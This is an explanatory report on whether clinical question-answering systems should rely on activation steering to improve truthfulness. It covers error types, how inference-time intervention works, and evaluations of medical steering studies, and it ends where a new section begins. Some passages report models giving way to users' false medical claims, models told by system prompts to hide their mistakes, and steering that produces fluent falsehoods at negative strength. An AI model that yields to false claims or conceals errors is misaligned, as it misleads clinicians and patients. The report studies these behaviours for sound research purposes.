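# Whether clinical question-answering systems should rely on inference-time truthfulness edits

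## Clinical question answering and the errors an edit is meant to fix

A clinical question-answering system is software that answers medical questions from clinicians or patients. A large language model writes the answers, and some of its statements are fluent but false, or are not supported by the source at hand. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, but they define the term differently, and some count every wrong exam answer as one.

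Activation edits are one of the newer ways to reduce these errors. While the model writes an answer, added code shifts some of the numbers it computes, with the aim of making the answer more truthful. The edit does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Research papers also call the technique steering, inference-time intervention or a truthfulness patch. How much it can help a medical tool depends on where the tool's answers come from and why they go wrong.

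### Three kinds of system

Some systems answer from what the model learned in training. Google's MedGemma, a family of open medical models, works this way when a developer sends it only a question. In its documentation, Google lists versions with 4 and 27 billion parameters and tells developers to validate the model for their own use before deploying it.

Other systems search the medical literature first and write their answers from what they find. The best-known is OpenEvidence, which Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026) describes as an AI search service for medical journals. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the 950,000 US clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries. Of these queries, 51.9% concerned clinical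 decisions, especially treatment. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer.

A system can also answer from a patient's own record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into its electronic health record. A clinician picks the data sources and a time range, the software puts that part of the chart in the model's prompt, and the clinician asks questions about it. Users most often want a summary. The team estimated that each summary contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations, which they define as statements the record does not support, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which they define as statements the record contradicts.

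These systems are already beginning to overlap. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, December 2026) reports that OpenEvidence now connects to any record system, so a single answer may draw on the model's memory, journals and the patient's chart.

### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long drug name usually takes several. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and another block, made up of units called neurons, transforms the result. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, uses the scores to pick one, and repeats the process.

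Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* that activations carry drug knowledge and that changing them can change an answer. They asked two 8-billion-parameter models which of two compounds was a vasoconstrictor and saved the activations. Then they asked which was a bronchoconstrictor, which made the other option correct, and replaced the activations at the drug-class tokens with the saved ones. In roughly the first ten layers, this shifted the models toward the answer to the first question.

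A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations without changing them. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, built probes to detect hallucinated answers to medical questions. They recorded activations at a single layer around the moment the model begins to answer, labelled each case as correct or hallucinated, and fitted a logistic regression. Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated case above a random correct one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Across four models, the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86.

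### Four ways to get one drug question wrong

Suppose a clinician asks whether a patient taking the cholesterol drug simvastatin can have the antibiotic clarithromycin. The answer is no, unless the patient stops simvastatin during the antibiotic course. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can cause muscle tissue to break down. A system might answer "yes" for any of four reasons.

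**The model lacks the fact.** Its training text may have barely covered the interaction or, for a newer drug, may have ended before anyone reported one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls errors confabulations if no change a developer can make while the model is running corrects them, and attributes them to absent or inaccessible memory.

**The model holds the fact but does not state it.** It might correctly list clarithromycin when asked which antibiotics to avoid with simvastatin, but miss the interaction when asked which drugs to avoid with clarithromycin. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in its original context, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in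 both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Written reasoning is therefore an alternative to an edit, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

Smaller open models show a similar gap between what they encode internally and what they output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used probes to rank candidate answers and found on average 40% more knowledge than the models' own output probabilities revealed, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Its questions were about spouses, authors and record labels. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on clinical cases. A probe separated hazardous from benign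 patient vignettes with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The 53-point gap the paper computes between these results is only a rough figure, because AUROC measures ranking rather than a detection rate, but the contrast is hard to dismiss.

Sometimes the failure is visible in the text. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models named the correct next step in their written reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1–9.1% of oncology items, depending on the model. A model can also use only part of what it recognises. Clinicians reviewed 300 responses for *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) and judged that the model recognised a revision to medical guidance in 92.3% of them but fully incorporated it in 52.0%.

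A model may ignore a passage in its prompt and answer from memory, even when the passage is a drug label that lists the relevant contraindication. *Task Matters* (2025) notes that early studies reported this tendency. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a plain retrieval system still hallucinated on 72.1% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions whose supplied evidence contradicted the model's memory. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) found a related problem with patient records, where models recognised relevant evidence much better than they inferred the patient's state or chose the next action. Scores for recognising evidence correlated at only 0.37 with scores for choosing actions, so a hospital that picks a model for how well it reads charts may not get one that acts on them well.

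**The model gives way to a user's false claim.** It answers "no", the clinician replies that a short course is fine, and the model agrees. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials of such exchanges on five open models, using false claims that a physician had checked. The models adopted the false claim 6.99% of the time when the user challenged a correct answer, compared with 2.53% when the claim was in the opening question. Reversals were most common, at 9.01%, when users said they were physicians, which is a problem for a tool used mostly by physicians. Placing the verified answer in the prompt reduced reversals only from 7.80% to 6.30%. Rates ranged from 0.41% to 14.12% across models, so a developer has to test the model it uses.

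In its basic form, an edit applies a push that developers computed beforehand from examples of true and false answers. That push contains no information about how, for example, clarithromycin affects simvastatin. Khwaja and colleagues could restore a specific answer because they copied activations from a run that already contained it. If the fact is in neither the model nor the prompt, an edit can at most make the model more hesitant or change its guess. An edit could help the model answer correctly if the model has learned the fact, the prompt contains it, or the model has just stated it correctly.

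*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It counted any departure from the reference answer as a hallucination and sorted the errors by whether the model held the fact, meaning that it could answer the same trivia question correctly when asked plainly. Steering removed up to 22% of errors where the model held the fact and under 8% where it did not, so at least 78% of errors remained even in the first group. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers assumed that steering can only work on held facts and used the result to validate their sorting.

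### Where an edit acts, and what it should aim for

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and groups the methods by which of five points they intervene at. Activation edits intervene at one of these points, the model's internal states.

| Point of intervention | Example for the simvastatin question | Typical access needed |
|---|---|---|
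| Input evidence | Put the current drug label in the prompt | Text interface |
| Token scores | Favour words that gain probability when the label is present | Scores for each possible next token |
| Internal states | Shift activations while the model writes | The running model's internals |
| Finished claims | Check the drafted "yes" against the label and revise it | Text interface |
| Decision to answer | Sample several answers and withhold them if they disagree | Text interface |

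Of the 116 works, 48 concern internal states and 29 of those date from 2026, though Huang attributes the concentration to the review's own emphasis. Only a method that brings in an outside source, at the input or when checking a draft, can supply a missing fact. All four errors can end in the same "yes", so a developer has to find out which one is occurring before choosing a method. For systems that use retrieval, Huang suggests supplying a verified passage, replacing it with a plausible false one, and changing the passage's position in an otherwise identical prompt.

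The review also separates faithfulness from truth. An answer is faithful if the supplied source supports it, and true if it matches the world. Suppose a system retrieves an old leaflet that wrongly lists clarithromycin as safe with simvastatin. If the system repeats that claim, its answer is faithful but false, whereas a correct warning against the combination would be unfaithful to the leaflet. Stanford's error counts for ChatEHR measure faithfulness to the record, so if the medication list omits simvastatin, a summary that also omits it would not count as an error, even if the patient takes it.

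An edit that pushes a model toward its sources could therefore do harm when the sources are bad. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took evidence from real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with invented words, unrelated drugs, household objects or poisons. The nine models they tested mostly reasoned as though the trials were genuine. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, the false treatments raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. These models already rely too heavily on the text they are given. A user's false claim is also text in the prompt, so an edit that stops a model from ignoring source passages might also make it more likely to accept that claim. Developers have to decide which error an edit targets and then check its effect on the others.

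### Who can apply one

An edit requires access to the running model's internals, because code has to overwrite activations between layers. MedGemma allows this because its weights are open, and according to Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement, the models run on a single graphics processor. A hospital that uses a closed model through an interface only sends and receives text, so it cannot apply an edit. ChatEHR calls its models through such interfaces. The company that runs a closed model could edit it, but its customers would then depend on a change they can't inspect or switch off.

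Ping and colleagues note that privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, push clinics toward hosting models themselves, which open weights make possible. Inference-time edits are therefore a real option for part of the sector.

### What "rely on" would require

Much of the evidence on medical edits comes from three sets of questions, whose contents Vankadaru and colleagues describe:

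- MedQA's English portion has 12,723 questions from professional medical board exams.
- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, across 21 subjects.
- PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical research, with 1,000 items that experts labelled and about 211,000 that software generated.

MedQA can no longer measure gains in the strongest systems. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported a 100% score on the exam in September 2026. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.4%, so the exam can still measure gains in small open models. Such exams leave out much of what happens in a clinic, including disagreement from colleagues.

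A developer can rely on an edit in two senses, which require different evidence. In the first, the edit is the only safeguard against false answers. The developer would then have to show that the edited system's remaining rate of harmful errors, counting all four kinds, is acceptable on the questions its users actually ask. The obstacle is that an edit cannot supply facts the model lacks. The developer could therefore make this case only if the model already contained nearly every fact its users need, and the case would weaken with each new drug or revised guideline.

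In the second sense, the edit is one of several safeguards, alongside retrieval, checks on drafts and the option to withhold an answer. The evidence then has to cover how the edit performs while the other safeguards are running, including how many wrong answers it makes right (corrections), how many right answers it makes wrong (disruptions), and whether it weakens the model's use of retrieved passages. Disruptions matter more as the underlying system improves. If a system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, an edit that corrects a fifth of the 100 errors and disrupts 3% of the 900 correct answers gains 20 right answers but loses 27.

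## How to build an activation edit and set its strength

Most truthfulness edits are based on a method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They targeted errors in which the model encodes a fact but does not state it. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, probes inside the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B separated true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's written answers.

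### Inference-time intervention, step by step

A developer needs a model with open weights and a set of questions with known true and false answers. Li and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They paired each TruthfulQA question with its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs.
2. They ran the model on every pair and saved the output of each attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs to predict whether the answer was true, and checked it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
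4. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024.
5. For each of these heads, they computed a direction: the mean activation for true answers minus the mean for false ones.
6. They measured the spread of the head's activations along that direction, as a standard deviation.
7. Each time the model generated a token, they shifted the activation of every chosen head along its direction.

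For one head and one token, the shift is:

a′ = a + α · σ · θ

Here a is the head's activation, a′ is the edited activation, and θ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The spread of the head's activations is σ, so the edit is larger in heads whose activations vary more. The strength α is the same for all heads. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing α or the number of heads to edit, so they tried a range of values and settled on α = 15.

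Graders score each TruthfulQA answer for whether it is true and whether it is informative. The benchmark's main score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. On Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the edit raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper's abstract describes these figures as truthfulness, but the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The graders were language models, and a human check found that they slightly overestimated truthfulness.

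The gain was much smaller when Alpaca had to rank ready-made answers. A true answer came first for 31.9% of questions with the edit and 27.8% without it. TruthfulQA also covers only falsehoods that people repeat because they believe a myth, such as the myth that scholars once thought the Earth was flat. A system that misses an interaction between two drugs is rarely repeating a popular myth. Li and colleagues also tested the same directions and strength on other question sets, where LLaMA-7B improved by 4.7 points on real Google queries, 1.5 on trivia and about 4.5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

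Raising α makes answers more truthful but less helpful, because the model replies "I have no comment" more often. Past a certain point, the product of truth and informativeness falls. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, the edit raised truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6% but the product only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the informative share dropped from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues advise users who are most concerned about false answers to increase the strength. They also write that the method alone is not "anywhere near sufficient for ensuring truthful answers", so it cannot serve as the only safeguard.

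Because the shift is the same for every token and every question, a developer can also build it into the model's bias terms, which are constants that each layer already adds. Li and colleagues released a Llama 2 model modified this way. It runs without extra code, but the edit is now part of the model file, so the operator cannot switch it off for a single answer.

### A worked example with two numbers

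Suppose a head's activation has only two numbers, with a mean of (1.2, 0.4) for true answers and (0.6, −0.4) for false ones. Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which already has a magnitude of 1. With a strength of 4 and a spread of 0.5, the edit adds 4 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to every activation, whatever the question.

Whether that helps depends on how the later layers use the activation. We can represent those layers with a pair of weights, called the readout. Multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the results gives the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. The readout differs between questions because the later layers also respond to the rest of the prompt.

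| | Simvastatin with clarithromycin (right answer: no) | Simvastatin with amoxicillin (right answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | (0.5, 1.0) | (−0.5, 0.2) |
| Activation before the edit | (0.5, −0.6) | (0.2, 1.0) |
| Margin before the edit | −0.35 (wrong) | 0.10 (right) |
| Activation after the edit | (1.7, 1.0) | (1.4, 2.6) |
| Margin after the edit | 1.85 (right) | −0.18 (wrong) |

The edit corrects the clarithromycin answer and disrupts the amoxicillin one, so the clinician now gets a warning against a harmless combination.

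A weaker edit would have done better here. Each unit of strength adds 0.55 to the clarithromycin margin and subtracts 0.07 from the amoxicillin margin. The clarithromycin answer becomes correct at a strength of about 0.64, and the amoxicillin answer becomes wrong only at about 1.43, so a strength of 1 corrects the first without disrupting the second. A real system must answer thousands of questions whose answers change at different strengths, so using one strength for all of them will usually correct some answers and disrupt others.

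### Where to edit

Li and colleagues edited only a few attention heads to leave the rest of the model alone, and their comparison supports this choice. On LLaMA-7B, the product score was 30.5% without an edit, 35.4% when they shifted all heads and 42.3% when they shifted only the best ones. They tuned the strength separately for each edit.

A fixed set of heads may still be wrong for a given question. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which heads matter for each question. They tested it on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model that scored 62.0% unedited. With the same fixed directions in every case, the model scored 69.0% using the heads that Li and colleagues' method selects and 74.2% using heads chosen per question. Randomly chosen heads gave 65.8%, so more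 than half of the older method's gain on this model did not depend on how the heads were chosen.

Other builders edit the whole output of a layer. This is simpler, with one direction per layer and no heads to rank, but it changes everything the layer passes on, so the choice of layer matters a lot. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried different layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80, and found that honesty edits worked best around layer 26. When they used a fixed edit to steer the model toward compassion, strong edits beyond layer 30 made the text incoherent.

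Editing at every layer can work better still if the developer trains the edits together. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward traits such as sycophancy. At equal coherence, their single-layer edit scored 74.7 out of 100 for showing the trait, and their all-layer edit scored 96.4. Showing a trait is a different task from getting facts right, so the design is worth trying in a medical system, but the developer should not assume it will improve accuracy.

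### One direction or many

A fixed direction takes little data to build, and it is much easier to test than one that changes with every question. Li and colleagues used 81 questions to find their heads, directions and settings. But Huang points out that even methods that leave the model's weights alone may need fresh calibration data before anyone can reproduce them, so a clinic that changes its model may have to collect activations and compute the directions again.

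A fixed direction may affect more than truthfulness, or shift the activations the wrong way for some questions. *TruthX* (2024) addressed the first problem with an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into a shorter code and rebuilds them. Its autoencoder produces separate codes for meaning and truthfulness, and the edit changes only the truthfulness code. The paper reports an average improvement of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models. Liao and colleagues found a much smaller gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the product score rose from 62.0% to 64.9%.

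In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each TruthfulQA question. The directions formed clusters, which they interpreted as different kinds of hallucination. Their method computes a separate direction for each cluster and applies them together. On LLaMA-7B, it raised the product score (the truthful share of answers multiplied by the informative share) from 23.1% to 42.3%, compared with 29.9% for Li and colleagues' method and 23.7% for random directions. The 142% improvement reported in the abstract is the relative rise in truthful answers alone, from 24.0% to 58.0%. These figures imply that the informative share fell from about 96% to 73%.

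The unedited LLaMA-7B scored 23.1% in this study and 30.5% in Li and colleagues' study, so a developer should compare methods only within one study's table.

Newer methods compute a direction for each question. *TruthFlow* (2025) uses a generative model that learns how activations for false answers must change to resemble those for true ones. Liao and colleagues start from the fixed direction and train a second network to adjust it, rewarding adjustments that make true answers more likely than false ones and the best answer more likely than other true ones. Combined with their choice of heads, this brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 85.1%. It also helped the model choose among supplied answers, where older edits did little. The model ranked the best answer first for 63.3% of questions, up from 39.1%.

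When Liao and colleagues trained the method on TruthfulQA and tested it elsewhere, the 24.2-point gain in ranking shrank to 5.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 3.7 points on trivia questions. The gain stayed positive in every pairing of training and test sets they tried. But most of it evidently came from training on questions like those in the test, so a medical developer would need medical training questions with graded answers. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not suit questions whose answers nobody can verify.

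### How strong to make it

The best strength can differ between questions, as in the worked example, and between formats for the same model. The code page for ICTNLP's *TruthX* lists a strength of 4.5 for Llama-2-7B-Chat when it ranks multiple-choice answers and 1.0 when it writes its own. Medical studies often tune and test on exams, while a clinical tool writes text, so the strength that works best on an exam may be several times too high for the tool. With a negative strength, the *TruthX* edit produces fluent but false text.

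*Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LITO, a method in which the model answers each question five times, at edit strengths from 5 to 25. A small classifier then predicts from the activations which answers are correct. LITO returns the answer with the highest model probability among those predicted correct, or replies "I have no comment" if there are none. Declining is useful when the model lacks the fact. For example, Llama2-Chat-7B gave a wrong answer at every strength when asked which flag is red with a gold star, so the only truthful option was to decline.

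The team tested LITO on Natural Questions, trivia, school science and TruthfulQA. Its score combines accuracy with truthfulness and counts a declined question as truthful, so some of the benefit comes from declining rather than from better answers. For Llama2-Chat-7B on Natural Questions, the score rose from 29.2 to 38.8, while the best single strength, picked with hindsight, reached 31.7. On science questions the gain was under one point. A much simpler rule, which picks the most confident of the five drafts and declines if its confidence is 0.6 or less, scored 33.5 on Natural Questions and slightly beat LITO with Vicuna on trivia.

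LITO takes five times as long as a single edited answer, and its developers tested it only on answers of a phrase or a sentence. Answering a clinician's question about managing a patient usually takes several paragraphs, in which only one sentence may be wrong.

Adjusting the strength while the model writes preserves more of its helpfulness than keeping the strength fixed. In Wang and colleagues' method, a probe estimates how truthful each activation looks, and the edit weakens as the estimate rises. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) applies control theory, which engineers use to hold a system near a target without excessive force. On Llama-3-8B, its method improved the TruthfulQA product by about 17% and kept over 96% of answers informative. This suggests that a developer can avoid much of the loss of helpfulness by setting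 the strength more carefully.

Heyman and Vandeputte reached a similar design by measuring how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. The instruction shifted activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a constant edit shifts every token by the same amount. They therefore trained an edit that imitates the prompt's effect and computes its strength at each token from that token's activation.

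### Always on, or behind a gate

An edit that runs on every question also runs on those the model would have answered correctly. A gate is a detector that switches the edit on only when it seems necessary. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the gate to the formula as a number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies the push, so the model runs unedited when g is 0.

In the two-number example, a simple gate would have prevented the disruption. Multiplying an activation's two numbers by the matching numbers in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and adding the results gives a score that is higher toward the true side. The true mean scores 1.04 and the false mean 0.04, so the midpoint is 0.54. The clarithromycin activation scores −0.18 and the amoxicillin activation 0.92. A gate that applies the edit only to scores below 0.54 would let it correct the clarithromycin answer and leave the amoxicillin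 answer unchanged. This works here because both activations fall on the correct side of the midpoint. If a right answer's activation fell on the false side, the gate would still apply the edit, which could make the answer wrong.

Weng and colleagues' gate sets the strength of the edit for each question as a whole. It learns which activation patterns are typical of questions that need an edit, then measures how much of a new question's activation fits them. The edit runs at full strength when the fit is good and fades out quickly when it is poor. Developers can build the gate using only examples of questions that need editing. Together with directions computed for each question, it improved on plain Llama-3 by 7.6% on TruthfulQA. However, the gate separates kinds of question, and a medical tool receives mostly one kind, so it might apply the edit to nearly all of them, including those the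 model already gets right.

Herbster and colleagues tested gated edits, which change only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. They wrote system prompts that told a model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and used edits to restore honesty. One gated method moves each dishonest token to a target on the honest side. Another mirrors it across the boundary, so tokens just over the line barely move. On Llama-3.3-70B, the gated edits and a constant push brought honesty to similar levels, roughly 62–77 out of 100, but the constant push did more damage to general abilities and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. These models had the correct information and were told to conceal it, which is an easier problem for an edit than missing knowledge of a drug interaction. Researchers have also tried a gated edit on medical questions.

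### Edits against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants more truthful answers can also write a better prompt or fine-tune the model, meaning train its weights further on good answers. Liao and colleagues ran these alternatives and most of the edits above on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the following results on TruthfulQA:

| Method | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
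|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 69.5 | 89.2 | 62.0 |
| Prompt with example answers | 67.4 | 98.4 | 66.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.2 | 97.6 | 69.5 |
| Inference-time intervention | 79.8 | 86.4 | 69.0 |
| TruthX | 71.8 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| LITO | 84.6 | 62.3 | 52.6 |
| Adaptive activation steering | 79.6 | 91.2 | 72.6 |
| Query-routed editing | 89.6 | 95.0 | 85.1 |

Every edit produced more truthful answers but fewer informative ones than prompting or fine-tuning did. The original method only ties with fine-tuning on the product of truthfulness and informativeness. LITO has the second-highest truthfulness in the table but the lowest product, because it declines to answer so often. A hospital that would rather have no answer than a wrong one might still prefer it. Query-routed editing has clearly the highest product, but Liao and colleagues designed the method themselves and both trained and tested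 it on TruthfulQA questions.

Earlier studies found prompting harder to beat. In Li and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA-7B, with few training questions, a prompt with example answers reached a product of 49.5%, the edit 43.5% and the two together 51.4%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the edit reached 39.1%, such a prompt 39.5% and the combination 46.6%. An edit that greatly improves on the bare model may therefore add only a few points to a decent prompt, so the fair baseline for a clinical tool is the prompt it will use.

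Activation edits performed poorly in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on a task other than truthfulness. The benchmark measured how well each method could get a model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and whether they still addressed the request. Across 500 concepts and two Gemma models, prompting averaged 0.894 and the fine-tuning methods between 0.615 and 0.741. A direction computed from the difference of means, the kind that Li and colleagues used, scored 0.239. Raising the strength of any edit made the answers worse at addressing the request. Directions taken from probes detected concepts very well, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 when used for steering, which suggests that a direction that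 detects a concept well may not be useful for steering.

Edits have since caught up with prompting on this test. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer edit scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, however, the edited model's answers were noticeably less relevant to the request. Wu and colleagues had also got weak results in 2025 from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted this finding in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), showing that well-chosen features come close to the performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, so this result does not show that such edits outperform a good prompt.

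Activation edits are still weak at enforcing precise instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested whether models followed formatting rules, such as dividing a response into sections. The best edit beat a written instruction on two of four models, but on the most capable one, Gemma-2-9B, it scored 71.9% against 85.7% for the instruction. A single direction can make a model use sections, but it can't specify that there should be three. Many of the rules a clinical tool must follow are this precise, such as a dose limit or a requirement to cite the current label, and these belong in the prompt.

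Combining the instruction with an edit gave the best results. On Gemma-2-9B, the instruction plus a single-layer edit reached 93.1% obedience with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised obedience from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

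## Medical studies that report gains from editing

Since January 2026, several research teams have reported that activation edits make medical models more accurate or harder to mislead. Two of the studies concern questions about text, and both compare the edited model with the same model given a minimal prompt. The others concern medical images, mostly chest X-rays.

### True/false questions

Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, asked whether an edit called MEDASSESS-X could replace the medical training that developers often give their models. They used 1,077 true/false questions about consumer health, clinical knowledge and anatomy, such as whether the pancreas produces insulin. Medical experts had reviewed the questions, of which 861 were for training and 216 for testing.

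The questions cover triage, medical literature and advice to patients. For each category, the team computed a difference-of-means direction from 200 training examples, using activations from the next-to-last layer. A small classifier assigns each new question to a category, and the edit adds the matching direction at a strength of 1.0. There is no gate, so the edit runs on every question.

The study tested it on nine models, including three older ones trained on biomedical text (BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioGPT). The safety error rate below is the share of wrong answers on a safety-critical subset of the questions.

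| Model | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, edited | Safety error rate, unedited | Safety error rate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| T5-Large | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| BioBERT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
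| PubMedBERT | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BioGPT | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points and safety errors fell by 33–39%. The reduction of up to 50% cited in the abstract occurred only in advice to patients, where the average safety error rate fell from 0.24 to 0.11 after the edit.

A 5-point gain on 216 questions is about 11 more correct answers. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 0.82 on a test this small is also about ±5 points. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions can be more precise, but it requires knowing how many answers changed in each direction. If the edit corrected 11 answers and made none wrong, the gain would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). If it corrected 30 and made 19 wrong, the net gain would be the same, but chance would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time.

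Ray and colleagues report only the net gain, with no significance test or confidence interval. They also don't give the size of the safety-critical subset, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the drop in safety errors. All nine models improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all answered the same 216 questions.

The team tested whether any disturbance of the activations would help. Editing along a random direction raised average accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.79, while the full method reached 0.84. Using a single direction for all three categories reached 0.81, so about half of the gain came from matching the direction to the category.

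These averages conflict with the results for the individual models. The nine edited accuracies in the table average 0.82, not 0.84. The accuracies by category are 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83, and no weighted average of them can equal 0.82. The paper does not explain the difference, which changes the average gain from about 5 points to 6.

The team also writes that they chose the edit's strength on a validation set, but they describe only a training set and a test set. Their results at strengths of 0 and 1.0 match the test results exactly on every measure, which suggests that they used the test questions to choose it. This would make the edit look better than it is, though probably not by much, since accuracy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 at every strength above zero. The text also reports that the edit adds 7–9% to the running time, but the published figures show the edited models running faster.

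The edit may still work, but the gain is small and the reporting is imprecise, so a developer should repeat the experiment on a larger set of questions before relying on it.

### When a push toward "yes" looks like better diagnosis

Tests with two possible answers have another weakness. If a model answers "no" too often, an edit that makes "yes" more likely will raise its score, even if the model is no better at telling the cases apart. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three small models that read chest X-rays.

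The team tested how well each model detected pneumonia in children, using 624 images, 390 of them labeled as pneumonia. They built one direction from 30 statements that pneumonia was present and 30 that it was absent, and another from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 without. As a control, they built a third from general "yes" and "no" phrases. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a model detects with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that are correct.

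Changing the cut-off for answering "yes" improved the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma as much as the edit did, and it is a much simpler change. With the default cut-off of 0.5, the direction built from pneumonia statements raised the model's F1 from 0.576 to 0.868, but the control direction raised it to 0.873. When the team used separate images to choose the best cut-off for each version of the model, the unedited model scored 0.891 and the edited one 0.885.

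Only one model, NV-Reason-CXR-3B, clearly improved after the cut-off adjustment. Its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the direction from statements and to 0.873 with the one from images, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. But answering "yes" to every image in this test also scores 0.769, so the unedited model was useless as a classifier. The edit made it usable, though it still raised a false alarm for about four in ten healthy children, and the unedited MedGemma scored higher. For the third model, CheXOne-3B, the best direction added 0.014, well within the margin of error. Before the cut-off adjustment, random directions had moved that model's score about as much as the chosen ones.

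MEDASSESS-X needs the same kind of control. Its answers are also single words, and if "false" was the right answer to most of the training examples, its directions may partly just favour the word "false". A direction built from unrelated "true" and "false" replies could rule this out, but random directions can't because they don't favour either word consistently.

### Keeping to the patient's record under pressure

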